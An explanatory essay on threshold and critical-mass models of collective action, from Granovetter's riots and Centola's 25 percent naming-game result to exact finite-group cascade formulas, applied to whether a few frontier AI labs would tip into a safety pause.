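# Why mass tipping models transfer poorly to a handful of actors

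## How the threshold model of crowds works

Threshold models describe mathematically how people decide to join a collective action. Each person faces a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to riot, go on strike or start using birth control, and has a threshold, which is the number or share of others who must act before that person does. The sociologist Mark Granovetter gave the idea its best-known form in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), adapting it from Thomas Schelling's work on how neighborhoods become racially segregated. Granovetter showed that two crowds of almost identical people can behave in completely different ways, because each person's decision prompts the next person's, and if one person doesn't act, those who would have followed may not act either.

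Scholars soon extended the model beyond crowds. A survey of the literature, *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, lists a 1992 paper that applied threshold models to international relations and a 2004 paper on the spread of market-oriented policies between countries. Reporting on artificial intelligence now uses the same vocabulary. In July 2026 the news site Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that momentum for a pause had reached "a historic tipping point", and that no single lab could risk slowing down alone. That month 1,171 employees of frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and each country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. Six weeks later the four biggest labs endorsed a slower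 pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

This situation resembles a crowd in which everyone is waiting for everyone else. But a riot may have hundreds of participants, and only a handful of companies build frontier models. Whether a result about crowds can predict what five firms or five states will do depends on what the threshold model assumes about the crowd. Building the model from the beginning makes those assumptions easiest to see.

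### A hundred people in a square

Granovetter used riots as his main example, but he meant the model to apply to any yes-or-no decision whose costs and benefits depend on how many others make the same choice. Rioting gets safer as more people join, because the police are less likely to catch any one member of a large mob. People differ in how much safety they need and how much they want to riot. A person's threshold combines these differences into one number, the level of participation at which the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs for that person. People with a threshold of zero, whom Granovetter called instigators, will riot even if nobody else does. He gave a threshold of 100 percent to people who won't riot whatever happens.

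Suppose there are 100 people in a square, with thresholds running from 0 to 99 and one person at each number. The instigator, whose threshold is 0, breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins. There are now two rioters, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and this continues until all 100 are rioting. A cascade is a sequence like this, in which each person who joins brings the number of rioters up to the next person's threshold.

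If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the instigator would still break a window, but everyone else would be waiting for at least two rioters. The riot would end with one rioter and 99 onlookers. This change raises the crowd's average threshold from 49.5 to 49.51.

The two crowds differ in only one respect, but Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the first event as a crowd of radicals on the rampage and the second as a demented troublemaker among solid citizens. It is therefore risky to infer what a group's members wanted from what the group did. The second crowd was also closer to a riot than it looks. If any one of the 99 onlookers had thrown a stone, for whatever reason, there would have been two rioters, and the other 98 would have followed.

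Even a group whose members are all keen to act may do nothing. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, imagined a group in which everybody has threshold 1. Each member needs only one companion, but nobody moves because there is no instigator. They also gave the general condition for a cascade to take in all N members of a group: at every level of participation L, from zero to N − 1, more than L people must have thresholds of L or less. The cascade stops at the lowest L where this fails. In the altered crowd it fails at L = 1, because only the instigator has a threshold of 1 or less.

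### The rule and the diagonal line

The spread of thresholds over a group is its threshold distribution. Write F(x) for the share of the group with threshold x or less, and r(t) for the share who have joined by time t. Suppose 60 percent of a crowd is rioting now. The people rioting at the next step will be exactly those with thresholds of 60 percent or less, so the share rioting will be F(60 percent). In general:

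r(t+1) = F[r(t)]

Anyone who knows the threshold distribution and the starting level of participation can apply this rule repeatedly until the level stops changing. The final level is an equilibrium, at which no actor wants to change their decision given what the others do. At an equilibrium r, F(r) = r, meaning that the share taking part equals the share willing to take part at that level.

Equilibria can be found with a graph instead of repeated arithmetic. The horizontal axis shows current participation, from 0 to 100 percent, and the vertical axis shows participation at the next step. The curve F never falls from left to right, because a larger turnout never satisfies fewer thresholds. A 45-degree diagonal from the bottom left corner marks the points where participation stays the same from one step to the next. Tracing a cascade starts at the current level on the horizontal axis and moves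 straight up to the curve, which gives the next level. Moving sideways to the diagonal makes that level the new current one, and moving up or down to the curve again gives the level after that. Participation grows where the curve lies above the diagonal and stops changing where the two meet.

In the first crowd in the square, the curve stays just one person above the diagonal all the way up. That gap is enough for everyone to riot, but replacing one person makes the curve touch the diagonal.

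Some meetings of curve and line hold better than others. A worked example in a textbook chapter, *Threshold Models* (2009), has ten people with thresholds 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 and 8, plus one who will never join. Counting how many are willing at each level of expected turnout gives this:

| Expected turnout | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
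| People willing to come | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The two rows agree at 0, 4 and 9, so this group has three equilibria. If five people participate at first, the rule gives seven, then eight, then nine. If three participate, it gives two, then one, then none. People can drop out in this version, whereas in Granovetter's simplest version they stay once they have joined. The equilibria at 0 and 9 are stable, meaning that participation returns to them after a small disturbance. The equilibrium at 4 is unstable, because one more participant moves the group to 9 and one fewer moves it to 0.

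An unstable equilibrium of this kind is the model's tipping point, the level of participation beyond which new participants prompt still more people to join. On the graph, the curve crosses the diagonal from below at this point. The critical mass is the smallest group of initial participants that carries a population past its tipping point, and here it is five people. Both numbers depend entirely on this group's thresholds, so ten people with different thresholds could have a different tipping point, or none.

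### Two crowds with the same average

An even spread of thresholds from 0 to 99 is artificial, and the riot's fragility might depend on it. Granovetter therefore also tried the bell-shaped normal distribution, which one would expect if nothing in particular distorts people's preferences. He took 100 people with an average threshold of 25 and varied only the standard deviation, which measures how widely the thresholds scatter around that average.

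When the standard deviation of thresholds is small, almost nobody riots. As it grows, the equilibrium rises gradually to about six rioters, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. Beyond that, the number slowly declines toward half the crowd, because a very wide spread also means that some people will never join.

The diagonal line helps explain the jump. When thresholds cluster tightly around 25, few people have very low ones, so the curve meets the diagonal near the bottom and then dips below it. There is another stable equilibrium near 100, but a crowd that starts with no rioters cannot reach it. Widening the spread adds people with low thresholds and raises the part of the curve that dips. At a spread of 12.2, the bottom of the dip just touches the diagonal. With slightly more spread, the curve stays above the diagonal until near 100, so the riot can grow to include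 almost everyone, even though only about two people in the hundred are ready to riot unprompted. Nothing about the crowd's mood or grievances changes abruptly at 12.2, and Granovetter admitted that he had no sociological explanation to go with the geometric one.

Worden's *Thresholds and abrupt social change*, a popular treatment, compares a similar pair of communities, both with an average threshold of 45 percent. Participation reaches about 90 percent in the community where thresholds have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. It stalls at about 5 percent where the standard deviation is 25 points, even though 99 percent of that community's members would take part if they could get past the gap.

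### Acting on what others are expected to do

So far people have reacted to rioters they can see, but people often have to decide without seeing anyone. Someone deciding at breakfast whether to go to an afternoon protest has to act on a guess about the turnout. *Threshold Models* therefore defines a threshold in terms of expected participation. Reacting to a visible crowd is then a special case, in which people expect the next turnout to equal the last one.

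A change in expectations alone can move a group from a low equilibrium to a high one. If all ten people in the table expect nobody to come, nobody comes, but if they all expect nine to come, nine do. Both expectations prove correct, even though the people and their thresholds are the same. A published forecast of turnout can therefore help make itself true, a possibility Herbert Simon analyzed for elections in 1954.

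Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, built a theory of revolutions on this idea. People who dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, so a hated regime can enjoy near-unanimous public support. In one of Kuran's examples, there are stable equilibria with either nobody or 80 percent of the population openly backing the opposition, and a tipping point at 50 percent. If people come to expect 40 percent support, fewer than that declare themselves, expectations fall, and the opposition shrinks back to nothing. If they come to expect 60 percent, the opposition grows to 80 percent, though nobody's private opinion of the government need have changed. A shift in expectations can start a revolution only if the higher equilibrium exists. In another example, the only equilibrium is at zero, so no rumor of mass support, however large, can start one.

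Kuran's main case was Iran, where nearly everybody seems to have failed to foresee the revolution because people's thresholds were hidden. The CIA judged the Shah very secure in a September 1977 study, 16 months before the monarchy ended. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the revolution from exile, privately told close associates that the Shah would suppress the unrest.

### What the model assumes

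Granovetter thought the models might be useful in small groups as well as large ones, but he saw their greatest promise in situations where many actors respond to one another with few precedents and little existing structure. That description does not obviously fit states bound by treaties or companies that have competed for years.

Granovetter also required that people respond to one another. If everyone on a street opens an umbrella when it starts to rain, this looks like a very fast cascade, but people may not be influencing one another at all. In that case nearly all thresholds are at 0 or 100 percent, and he considered the model effectively falsified. This problem arises in groups of any size, but the assumptions that follow are harder to satisfy when there are few actors.

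A smooth curve F describes a population's thresholds well when there are many actors, because individual quirks average out. Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population*, calls this smooth picture incomplete for any finite group, since chance decides which thresholds are present. Granovetter knew this too. He calculated that if crowds of 100 were drawn at random from a city with evenly spread thresholds, more than half would produce no rioters or only one.

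**Everyone counts equally.** The rule counts how many people are rioting, regardless of who they are. Granovetter relaxed this by letting friends weigh more than strangers. For example, a person with a threshold of 50 percent, in a crowd of 100 with 48 rioters, stays out if everyone counts equally. But if the person has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them rioting, and gives each friend double weight, the rioters count for 15 × 2 + 33 = 63 and the others for 5 × 2 + 47 = 57. The perceived share of rioters is then 63 out of 120, or 52.5 percent, and the person joins. In computer simulations with weights like these, the first crowd's full riot was very easily disrupted, and for most of the settings tested the most common result was a single rioter. The second crowd's failed riot changed less, as adding friendships rarely produced more than five or ten rioters.

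Granovetter's simple model also assumes that everyone watches everyone else, which he thought unrealistic for large events. The Watts riot of 1965, for example, consisted of more than 1,850 separate incidents over five days. A handful of rival firms probably fits this assumption better than a city does.

The threshold model assumes that no single person's choice decides whether the riot succeeds or changes what it is worth to the others. When someone joins, the only effect is that the count goes up by one. Kuran makes this assumption explicit. In his account, individuals know that they have a negligible influence on which political order wins, so they treat the outcome as given and choose sides based on personal rewards and personal integrity.

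Granovetter's decision not to use game theory, the mathematics of choices among actors whose results depend on one another, rests on the same assumption. A game theorist would want a table of what each actor gets from every combination of choices. For 100 people with two options each, that means about 10^30 combinations, and Granovetter replaced the table with a single threshold per person. He acknowledged that thresholds show where a group ends up but not whether its members like the outcome. With five actors, the full table has 32 combinations, so there is much less reason to replace it.

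In Granovetter's model, a threshold belongs to one person in one situation, and the arrival of the police can change it. The model needs thresholds to stay fixed only long enough for the group to reach equilibrium. Granovetter suggested estimating them from the order in which people join, and reported an attempt by David Dozier, who had records of when each woman in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 of the villages to relate women's thresholds to their characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. The threshold method predicted adoption better than standard methods once those characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, although Granovetter cautioned that some of the characteristics could not have been measured in advance. The procedure requires many similar people who have already faced the same choice. It also treats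 a threshold as something to discover, and does not account for people who announce their thresholds or negotiate over them.

**The model assumes people become more willing to join as others do.** Strictly, Granovetter required that the net benefit of joining cross zero only once, from negative to positive, as participation grows. He gave two cases where it would turn negative again. A diner avoids both an empty restaurant and one so full that the wait is unbearable. A cautious rioter joins when 50 percent of the crowd is rioting but leaves at 90 percent, fearing that such a large riot will bring reprisals. With people like these, the number of participants may never stabilize.

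Economists call choices strategic complements when others' joining makes joining more attractive, and strategic substitutes when it makes joining less attractive. The threshold model assumes complements, an assumption that needs checking even for crowds. *Protests as Strategic Games* (Cantoni, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with more than 1,200 university students in Hong Kong before the city's annual July 1 protest march. A week before the march, researchers asked the students about their own plans and their guesses about others. The day before, they told a random subset how many of their fellow students were planning to go. Contrary to what a threshold model predicts, students who had guessed too low raised their estimates of turnout and became less likely to march, while those who had guessed too high lowered their estimates and became more likely to march.

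Expecting a larger turnout can make some people more likely to protest (a complement) and others less likely (a substitute), sometimes at the same event. Hager and colleagues shifted activists' beliefs about turnout before two right-wing rallies in Germany and the counterrallies against them. Right-wing activists treated their side's turnout as a substitute for their own participation, while left-wing activists treated it as a complement. Cantoni and colleagues suspect that complements prevail in one-off confrontations that end with either the dictator or the movement crushed, and that substitutes are more likely in long campaigns, where people who miss one march can join the next.

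## Where the 25 percent figure comes from and what it measures

Tipping points differ from group to group, but the 25 percent figure has come to be associated with social change in general. *Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) reported an online game in which groups of strangers settled on a name for a face, and planted players then tried to replace that name. The planted players succeeded once they made up about 25 percent of the group.

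The 25 percent were a committed minority, meaning people who always play the new behavior whatever others do. The figure is therefore a critical mass, not any individual player's threshold.

Earlier estimates of this critical mass ran from 10 percent, in simulations of how linguistic conventions change, to nearly 40 percent, in observational work on gender conventions. Researchers couldn't settle the matter by observation, because nobody can rerun a society with a slightly larger minority. Centola and colleagues built small artificial societies so that they could repeat the process with minorities of different sizes.

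### A face, a name and ten cents

The researchers recruited 194 people over the internet and divided them into 10 groups of 20 to 30. Each group saw a picture of one face, which stayed the same throughout. In every round the software paired members at random, and both members of a pair typed a name for the face at the same time. Each player gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't, though nobody's total could fall below zero. Each player then saw what the other had typed and moved on to a new random partner.

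Players could not tell which member of the group they were paired with, or whether they had met that partner before, and they saw only their own partners' choices. They were paid for matching one partner at a time, not for agreement across the group, but every group soon settled on one name. The researchers treated a name as established when all but at most two participants were using it.

At that point the confederates, who worked for the researchers, all began typing the same new name and continued until the game ended. The new name came from those that groups had often settled on in earlier experiments, such as Mary, so it was no more unusual than the old one.

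The 10 groups formed five pairs. Both groups in a pair were the same size, but one had a committed minority of confederates below 25 percent and the other had 25 percent or more. In one pair, the difference was a single confederate. In the groups below 25 percent, an average of only 6 percent of the ordinary participants were using the new name by the final round, and people who tried it tended to switch back. In groups where confederates made up 25 to 27 percent, between 72 and 100 percent of the others adopted the new name, and in the group with 31 percent, everyone did.

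That pair resembles Granovetter's two crowds, where replacing one person stopped a riot. Still, ten groups give only a rough estimate of the critical mass, and the more exact figure comes from a model. The largest minority that failed was 21 percent of its group, and the smallest that succeeded was 25 percent. Centola and colleagues tested nothing in between, and in a group of 24 they couldn't have, because five confederates are 21 percent and six are 25 percent.

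### The rule behind the prediction

The model replaces the players with simulated agents. At each step, the computer randomly picks one agent as the speaker and another as the hearer. The speaker says whichever name it has heard most often in its last M turns as hearer, and the hearer adds that name to its memory. Committed agents always say the new name. The other agents start with only the old name in memory.

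Centola and colleagues estimated M by checking how well the rule predicted real players' choices. It predicted about 80 percent of the choices correctly when M was above 10, and they used M = 12 to simulate large populations. In these simulations, the new name stays rare for a very long time if committed agents make up less than about 24.2 percent of the population. Above that share, everybody adopts it.

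A short calculation shows where this limit comes from. Let C be the committed share and x the share of the whole population now using the new name. Let g(x) be the chance that somebody who listens to 12 random partners hears the new name more often than the old, with a coin toss to settle ties of six against six. The share using the new name next is then roughly:

x(next) = C + (1 − C) × g(x)

This formula's curve can be plotted against the same 45-degree diagonal as Granovetter's F(x). When C is small, the curve crosses the diagonal at a low level, and the new name stops spreading there. A larger C lifts the whole curve. At C = 24.2 percent, the dip in the curve just touches the diagonal, at a point where a little under a third of the population uses the new name. With any more committed agents, the dip stays above the diagonal and the new name keeps spreading.

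Each ordinary agent switches when more than half of the names in its memory are the new one. A minority of a quarter can win only because 12 partners are a small sample. Some agents happen to meet committed partners unusually often, switch, and add to what the others hear. An agent that could see the whole population accurately would wait until half of it had changed. The critical mass therefore rises with memory, and it also moves with how much people like each option:

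| Assumption in the model | Committed share needed |
|---|---|
| Agents remember 4 interactions | Just over 10% |
| Agents remember 12 | 24.2% |
| Agents remember 100 | About 40% |
| Agents remember 12, and the new name pays twice as much | Under 10% |
| Agents remember 12, and the old name pays twice as much | About 42% |

The first four figures match the simulations that Centola and colleagues ran. The last comes from the formula above, changed so that agents switch only when they have heard the new name more than twice as often as the old one. A minority can still win under this rule in the simulations too.

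Time also matters. The experimental groups played for an average of 45 rounds. In simulations that short, minorities of 25 to 30 percent did not always convert everyone, though they eventually would have.

Centola and colleagues wrote that "the critical mass value of 25% is not expected to be a universal value", and that different settings of the model would predict different figures. They thought the result might apply in organizations with clear boundaries and rewards for fitting in with peers, and to standards of behavior in online communities. The University of Pennsylvania's announcement of the paper, Sloane's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, made a much bolder claim in its subheading, that the figure "applies to any kind of movement or initiative".

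### Other groups, other numbers

Later work supports the idea that a committed minority can overturn a convention, but it has not found a fixed size for that minority. Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025), in *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks*, reviewed earlier studies and found an average tipping point of 24 percent in simulations and 27 percent in empirical studies. Tipping was possible anywhere from 10 to 43 percent, and they stressed that it was not inevitable. The averages are weaker support for a figure near 25 percent than they appear to be, because the review counted an event as tipping only when a new norm went from a minority of the population to a majority. A convention that falls only to a committed majority therefore could not raise the average.

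An experiment with smaller groups gave less clear results. In *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, Ye, Zino and colleagues (2021) set up 20 groups of 12 players, each including two, three or four bots. The bots first helped to establish one of two options, then switched to the other and kept choosing it. After each round the players saw how the rest of the group had split, and they shared a bonus only if everybody eventually chose the same option. In 16 of the 20 groups, everybody moved to the bots' new choice.

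With three bots, exactly 25 percent of the group, some groups switched quickly, some held out for many rounds and then switched suddenly, and some never switched within the 24 rounds. Ye and colleagues traced this to two habits that the simple rule leaves out. People tended to stick with their last choice, which delayed change, and to follow trends, which sped up change once it began. In their model, a minority below 25 percent could also succeed if the other players were sensitive enough to trends.

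The widest range of critical masses comes from populations of AI agents. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had large language models play a similar naming game in groups of 24 or 48. Each agent earned 100 points for matching its partner, lost 50 for failing, and saw a record of its last few rounds. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added committed agents that always gave the alternative. The critical mass ranged from 2 percent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 percent, depending on the language model and the name. One model's groups abandoned the weaker name without any committed agents.

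Two names with the same payoff can therefore differ greatly in how easily a committed group can displace them. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Indirect tipping* for pairs of emotion words in large simulated populations, using choice probabilities extracted from language models. In the DeepSeek population, a committed group of 3 percent could move everyone from "sadness" to "joy", but moving them back took more than 63 percent. For "joy" and "anger", the figures were much closer, at 21 percent in one direction and 29 percent in the other. Some switches happened spontaneously, while others were impossible for a committed group of any size. The critical mass depends on which convention is replacing which, as well as on the population.

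*Indirect tipping* also reports that the critical mass settles to a stable value only in large populations. In small ones, it can vary substantially from run to run because a few chance meetings affect what everyone remembers.

The group size that counts as large enough depends on the case. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, examined which of two words a population adopts when it starts with no convention. In small groups, early luck could decide the winner. Above a certain size, the same word won every time, but that size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the language model and the pair of words.

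These results show that the critical mass can move from almost nothing to a majority while the rules of the game stay nearly the same. They don't establish what it would be for companies or governments, because the agents are not people and each population consisted of copies of one model.

### One committed member out of five

Centola and colleagues simulated populations of 20 to 100,000, but their rule is simple enough to apply to a group of five.

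A group of five cannot be 25 percent committed, because one member is 20 percent of the group and two are 40 percent. Centola and colleagues noted a milder version of this rounding problem for groups of 20, where four committed members make 20 percent and five make 25 percent. If the tipping point lies between those shares, a group of 20 needs five committed members. The same reasoning would suggest that a group of five needs two.

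But one committed member may be enough in a group of five. Members can't partner with themselves, so each of the other four has four possible partners, and the committed member is 25 percent of those partners despite being only 20 percent of the group. This difference would hardly matter in a population of a thousand.

Suppose everyone except the committed member is still using the old name. Each time an ordinary member listens, there is a one in four chance of hearing the new name. The chance of having heard it in at least 7 of the last 12 interactions is:

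P(at least 7 of 12) = Σ C(12, k) × 0.25^k × 0.75^(12−k), for k = 7 to 12, ≈ 1.4%

Here C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k interactions out of 12. A six–six tie, which could also lead the member to switch, has a further 4 percent chance. Ignoring ties, the chance that at least one of the four ordinary members has a majority for the new name in memory at a given moment is about 5.6 percent.

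In a large population, a few such accidents barely affect what everyone else hears. If 200 people out of 1,000 are committed to the new name, then at any moment about three of the other 800 will have heard it in at least 7 of their last 12 interactions and will use it too.

Once one member of a group of five converts, each of the three still using the old name hears the new one from two of their four partners. If this lasts for 12 turns as hearer, each has about a 39 percent chance of a majority for the new name. The convert may well go back first, since three of the convert's four partners still use the old name. Many of these episodes will end without spreading the new name further, but there will be more of them. Centola and colleagues usually ran their simulations for 1,000 rounds, and an average member listens once per round. That would replace a 12-item memory about 83 times, giving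 four members more than 300 fresh chances to convert between them.

With two committed members, the other three hear the new name from half of their partners right away, and each soon has a 39 percent chance of a majority for it. A second committed member therefore makes the group flip much faster, though the group could also flip with only one.

With any number of agents, the model has only one state that a population can never leave, the one in which everyone has adopted the committed minority's name. A large population with a small committed minority takes so long to reach that state that the old convention is stable for practical purposes, which makes the limit at 24.2 percent look sharp. Five agents reach it soon enough that there is no comparable dividing line.

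Other models can leave only the timing of tipping in question, for different reasons. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated agents who copy the majority of their neighbors, past and present, while committed agents move around among them. In many of their setups the new convention always took over eventually, so they also measured how long it took. They found that the movement of committed agents did the most to speed it up.

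The calculation depends on a mistake that real actors would not make, so it doesn't show that one determined lab out of five will eventually bring the others round. When an ordinary member has heard the new name seven times out of 12 while everyone else is still using the old one, all seven came from the same committed partner. The rule makes that member act as if most of the group had changed, but a person who knew the partner's identity would see that one member was repeating itself.

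### What a group of labs or states lacks

The experiment's result depends on keeping partners anonymous. Players could not distinguish confederates from ordinary participants, so each name they heard looked like new evidence about the group. Frontier labs and governments know one another by name. If one lab calls for a pause in seven separate announcements, its rivals learn only that lab's position. They may also ask why it wants a pause, whereas players don't ask why an unknown partner types "Mary".

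Every player in the game also had the same power. In the simplest form of the theory, as Centola and colleagues described it, members of the minority have no more influence or resources than anyone else. Random pairing preserved that equality because each player was equally likely to meet every other.

The critical mass changes greatly when some actors have more connections than others. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed 10,000 simulated agents, again based on language models, on networks where a few agents had many connections and most had few. The median critical mass was 3 percent when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16 percent when they were scattered at random, and 35 percent when they held the least connected positions. These figures measure communication, and a country's or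 company's power has other sources too. Even so, whether a given number of committed actors is enough can depend heavily on which actors they are.

Players in the game could also change their minds repeatedly at little cost. A wrong guess cost 10 cents, and a player who tried the new name could return to the old one in the next round. The model relies on this repetition because its agents base their choices on 12 similar past interactions. A government deciding whether to ratify a treaty has usually not faced that decision a dozen times. A lab that stops a large training run cannot restart it quickly and cheaply, and its rivals may have moved ahead in the meantime. When decisions are rare and have serious consequences, a run of lucky encounters may never occur to set off a change, and an actor that does change may not be able to change back.

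Finally, the players faced a pure coordination problem, in which they had a financial reason to match their partners but none to care which name won. Once nearly everybody was typing the new name, a holdout lost money on almost every round, so joining became more attractive as others joined. Centola and colleagues also considered people who prefer the old name, but even then players earn nothing unless they match. A lab, by contrast, may gain by continuing to train while its competitors pause, free-riding on their restraint. For that lab, more participants can be a reason to stay out, and the committed shares measured in the naming game can't be used to estimate how many others would have to pause before it did.

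## What chance does to a cascade among five actors

Even if every lab became more willing to pause as others paused, and all labs counted equally, a threshold model would behave differently with five labs than with a crowd. This is because the smooth curve F(x) no longer describes the thresholds of the actors in the group.

F describes a large population, and the people who turn up are a sample of it. If half the population has thresholds of 50 percent or less, about half of a random crowd of 10,000 will have such thresholds, with a typical error of half a percentage point. The typical error is 5 points in a crowd of 100 and 22 points in a group of five. The rule r(t+1) = F[r(t)] leaves out these errors. Fontanari derives it from the law of large numbers, which implies that the share of participants with thresholds below any given level approaches F as the population grows without limit.

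A group of five has a list of five thresholds instead of a curve. Plotted on the same graph as F, the list forms a staircase with steps at least 20 percentage points high and flat stretches between them. If a flat stretch meets the diagonal, the cascade stops there. A cascade has to get past every level of participation in turn, so extra willing actors at one level cannot make up for a shortage at an earlier one.

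### A list with gaps

A full cascade requires that, at every level L, more than L actors have thresholds of L or less. *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (Fontanari, 2026) restates this condition by ordering the actors from lowest threshold to highest. After the instigator, the second actor must be willing to join one participant, the third must be willing to join two, and so on through the last actor.

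If five actors have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, all of them join. With thresholds of 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2, the instigator acts alone, because each of the others will join only after two actors have. The second group is still more willing to join on average, with a mean threshold of 1.6 rather than 2.

Gaps like this often appear by chance in Granovetter's crowds of 100, which are drawn at random from a city with evenly spread thresholds. By his figures, 37 percent of the crowds contain no instigator, and another 14 percent contain one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1. Just over half therefore stall at zero or one rioter. Two cities with the same distribution of thresholds could have very different histories of rioting only because of who happened to be in each crowd.

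A cascade is more likely to reach everyone in a random group of five than in a random crowd of 100. If each of five actors is equally likely to have a threshold of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, everyone joins 41 percent of the time, compared with 2.7 percent for the crowd. Early failures are about as common in both. In the group of five, there is no instigator 33 percent of the time, and a lone instigator with no followers 13 percent of the time.

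These two figures come from an old puzzle about parking, which Fontanari connects to the threshold model. Drivers enter a one-way street one at a time, and there are as many spaces as drivers. Each driver heads for a favorite space and, if it is taken, parks in the next free one. The lists of favorites that let everybody park are the same as the lists of thresholds that let everybody join. For N actors, there are (N + 1)^(N − 1) such lists out of N^N possible ones, or 1,296 out of 3,125 when N = 5.

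A cascade is more likely to reach everyone in a group of five than in a crowd of 100 because there are fewer steps at which it can stop. After two steps, a cascade among five is nearly complete, while one among 100 still has most of the crowd to recruit, and any gap in the remaining thresholds can end it.

### The exact solution

An even spread of thresholds is a special case because its curve lies along the diagonal. For other distributions, small groups had no exact formula until 2026, when Fontanari derived one for a cascade with a single instigator. Ishikawa and Fontanari then extended it to any number of instigators.

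Take N actors, one of them an instigator, and let the others have thresholds that are independent random draws from F. For the cascade to stop with exactly k participants, two things have to happen. Some set of k − 1 others must join, one step after another without a break, and everybody else must have a threshold above k/N. This gives:

P(k) = C(N − 1, k − 1) × Q(k) × [1 − F(k/N)]^(N − k)

The first factor counts the possible sets of recruits. Q(k) is the chance that the instigator would recruit k − 1 particular others, directly or through one another, if nobody else were present. The last factor is the chance that all the remaining actors do not join.

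Q(k) is the hard part, because the order of the thresholds matters. The solution uses the fact that a cascade within the set has to stop somewhere. If it doesn't stop at one participant, or two, or any other number short of k, then it reaches k. So Q(k) is whatever probability remains after subtracting all the earlier stopping points:

Q(k) = 1 − Σ C(k − 1, j − 1) × Q(j) × [1 − F(j/N)]^(k − j), for j = 1 to k − 1

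The formula is a recursion, which calculates each value from earlier ones. It starts from Q(1) = 1 because the instigator always acts. Rounding errors make it unusable on a computer above roughly 100 actors, so it works best for small groups, where the smooth curve is least accurate.

### One instigator and four others

Suppose thresholds follow the Beta(2,2) distribution, a symmetrical dome between 0 and 100 percent. The average threshold is 50 percent, and about 69 percent of actors have thresholds between 25 and 75 percent. The share of actors with thresholds at or below x is F(x) = 3x² − 2x³. Suppose also that 20 percent of the group are instigators, who act whatever their neighbors do.

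In an infinite population, everyone joins. Participation starts at 20 percent, which is enough for 10.4 percent of the other actors to join, raising the total to 28 percent. It then rises to 36, 43, 52, 62, 74, 87 and 96 percent, and finally to practically everyone. Ishikawa and Fontanari calculate that the critical share of instigators for this distribution is one-ninth, or 11.1 percent. At that share the curve just touches the diagonal at 25 percent participation, and with any more instigators it clears the diagonal. Twenty percent is well above the critical share, so a forecaster using the crowd model would be certain that everyone joins.

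Now make it a group of five, with one instigator. That is still 20 percent. Each of the other four would join after one participant with probability 0.104, after two with probability 0.352, after three with probability 0.648 and after four with probability 0.896. The recursion then gives:

| Final participants | Q(k) | Calculation of P(k) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.896⁴ | 64.5% |
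| 2 | 0.104 | 4 × 0.104 × 0.648³ | 11.3% |
| 3 | 0.0624 | 6 × 0.0624 × 0.352² | 4.6% |
| 4 | 0.0838 | 4 × 0.0838 × 0.104 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 0.1611 | 0.1611 | 16.1% |

The third row shows how the recursion works. Two particular actors both join the instigator unless both refuse to be second (probability 0.896²) or one follows and the other refuses to be third (probability 2 × 0.104 × 0.648). Subtracting these two probabilities from 1 leaves 0.0624.

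Among five actors, a cascade that was certain in the crowd succeeds about one time in six, and nearly two times in three the instigator gets no followers. The average number of participants, just under two, is a poor forecast because most groups end up with either one participant or five, and only 11 percent end up with exactly two.

Actors who can never join explain only some of the failures. In a group of five, an actor with a threshold above 80 percent can never join, because there are only four others. The chance that none of the four potential followers has such a threshold is 64.5 percent, which equals the chance of no followers because the distribution is symmetrical. Only a quarter of the groups without such an actor produce a full cascade. In the other three-quarters, every actor would join if enough others did, but the cascade stops because too few have joined to meet the next-lowest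 threshold.

When a single instigator sets off a cascade in a large population, the need for an unbroken sequence can make a large cascade far rarer than a count of the low thresholds would suggest. Fontanari at first thought that this problem of order would disappear in large populations and that enough low thresholds would suffice, but he corrected this in a later paper. The probabilities in the table still hold because the exact recursion did not depend on the mistaken approximation.

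These probabilities depend on a choice that would make no difference in a crowd. The formula measures a threshold as a share of the whole group, so one participant in five counts as 20 percent. An actor might instead consider only the other four, so that one participant counts as 25 percent. With the same Beta(2,2) thresholds measured this way, the chance of no followers falls to 51 percent and the chance of a full cascade rises to 40 percent. A government's "threshold of 50 percent" in a group of five is therefore ambiguous, because it could mean half of all five actors or half of the other four.

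### Less certain, and sometimes more likely

The result depends on whether the share of instigators is above or below the critical one-ninth. With two instigators among ten actors, the share is again 20 percent, and the recursion gives a 42 percent chance that no one follows and a 23 percent chance that everyone joins. With one instigator among ten, the share is 10 percent, just below the critical value. An infinite crowd with that share would always stall at about 17 percent participation. The group of ten still has nearly a 5 percent chance of a full cascade, because its thresholds are occasionally low enough to keep the cascade going until everyone has joined.

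Chance makes a cascade less likely in the first case and more likely in the second. The crowd model predicts a cascade above the critical share and none below it, but in a small group a cascade has only some probability of happening in either case.

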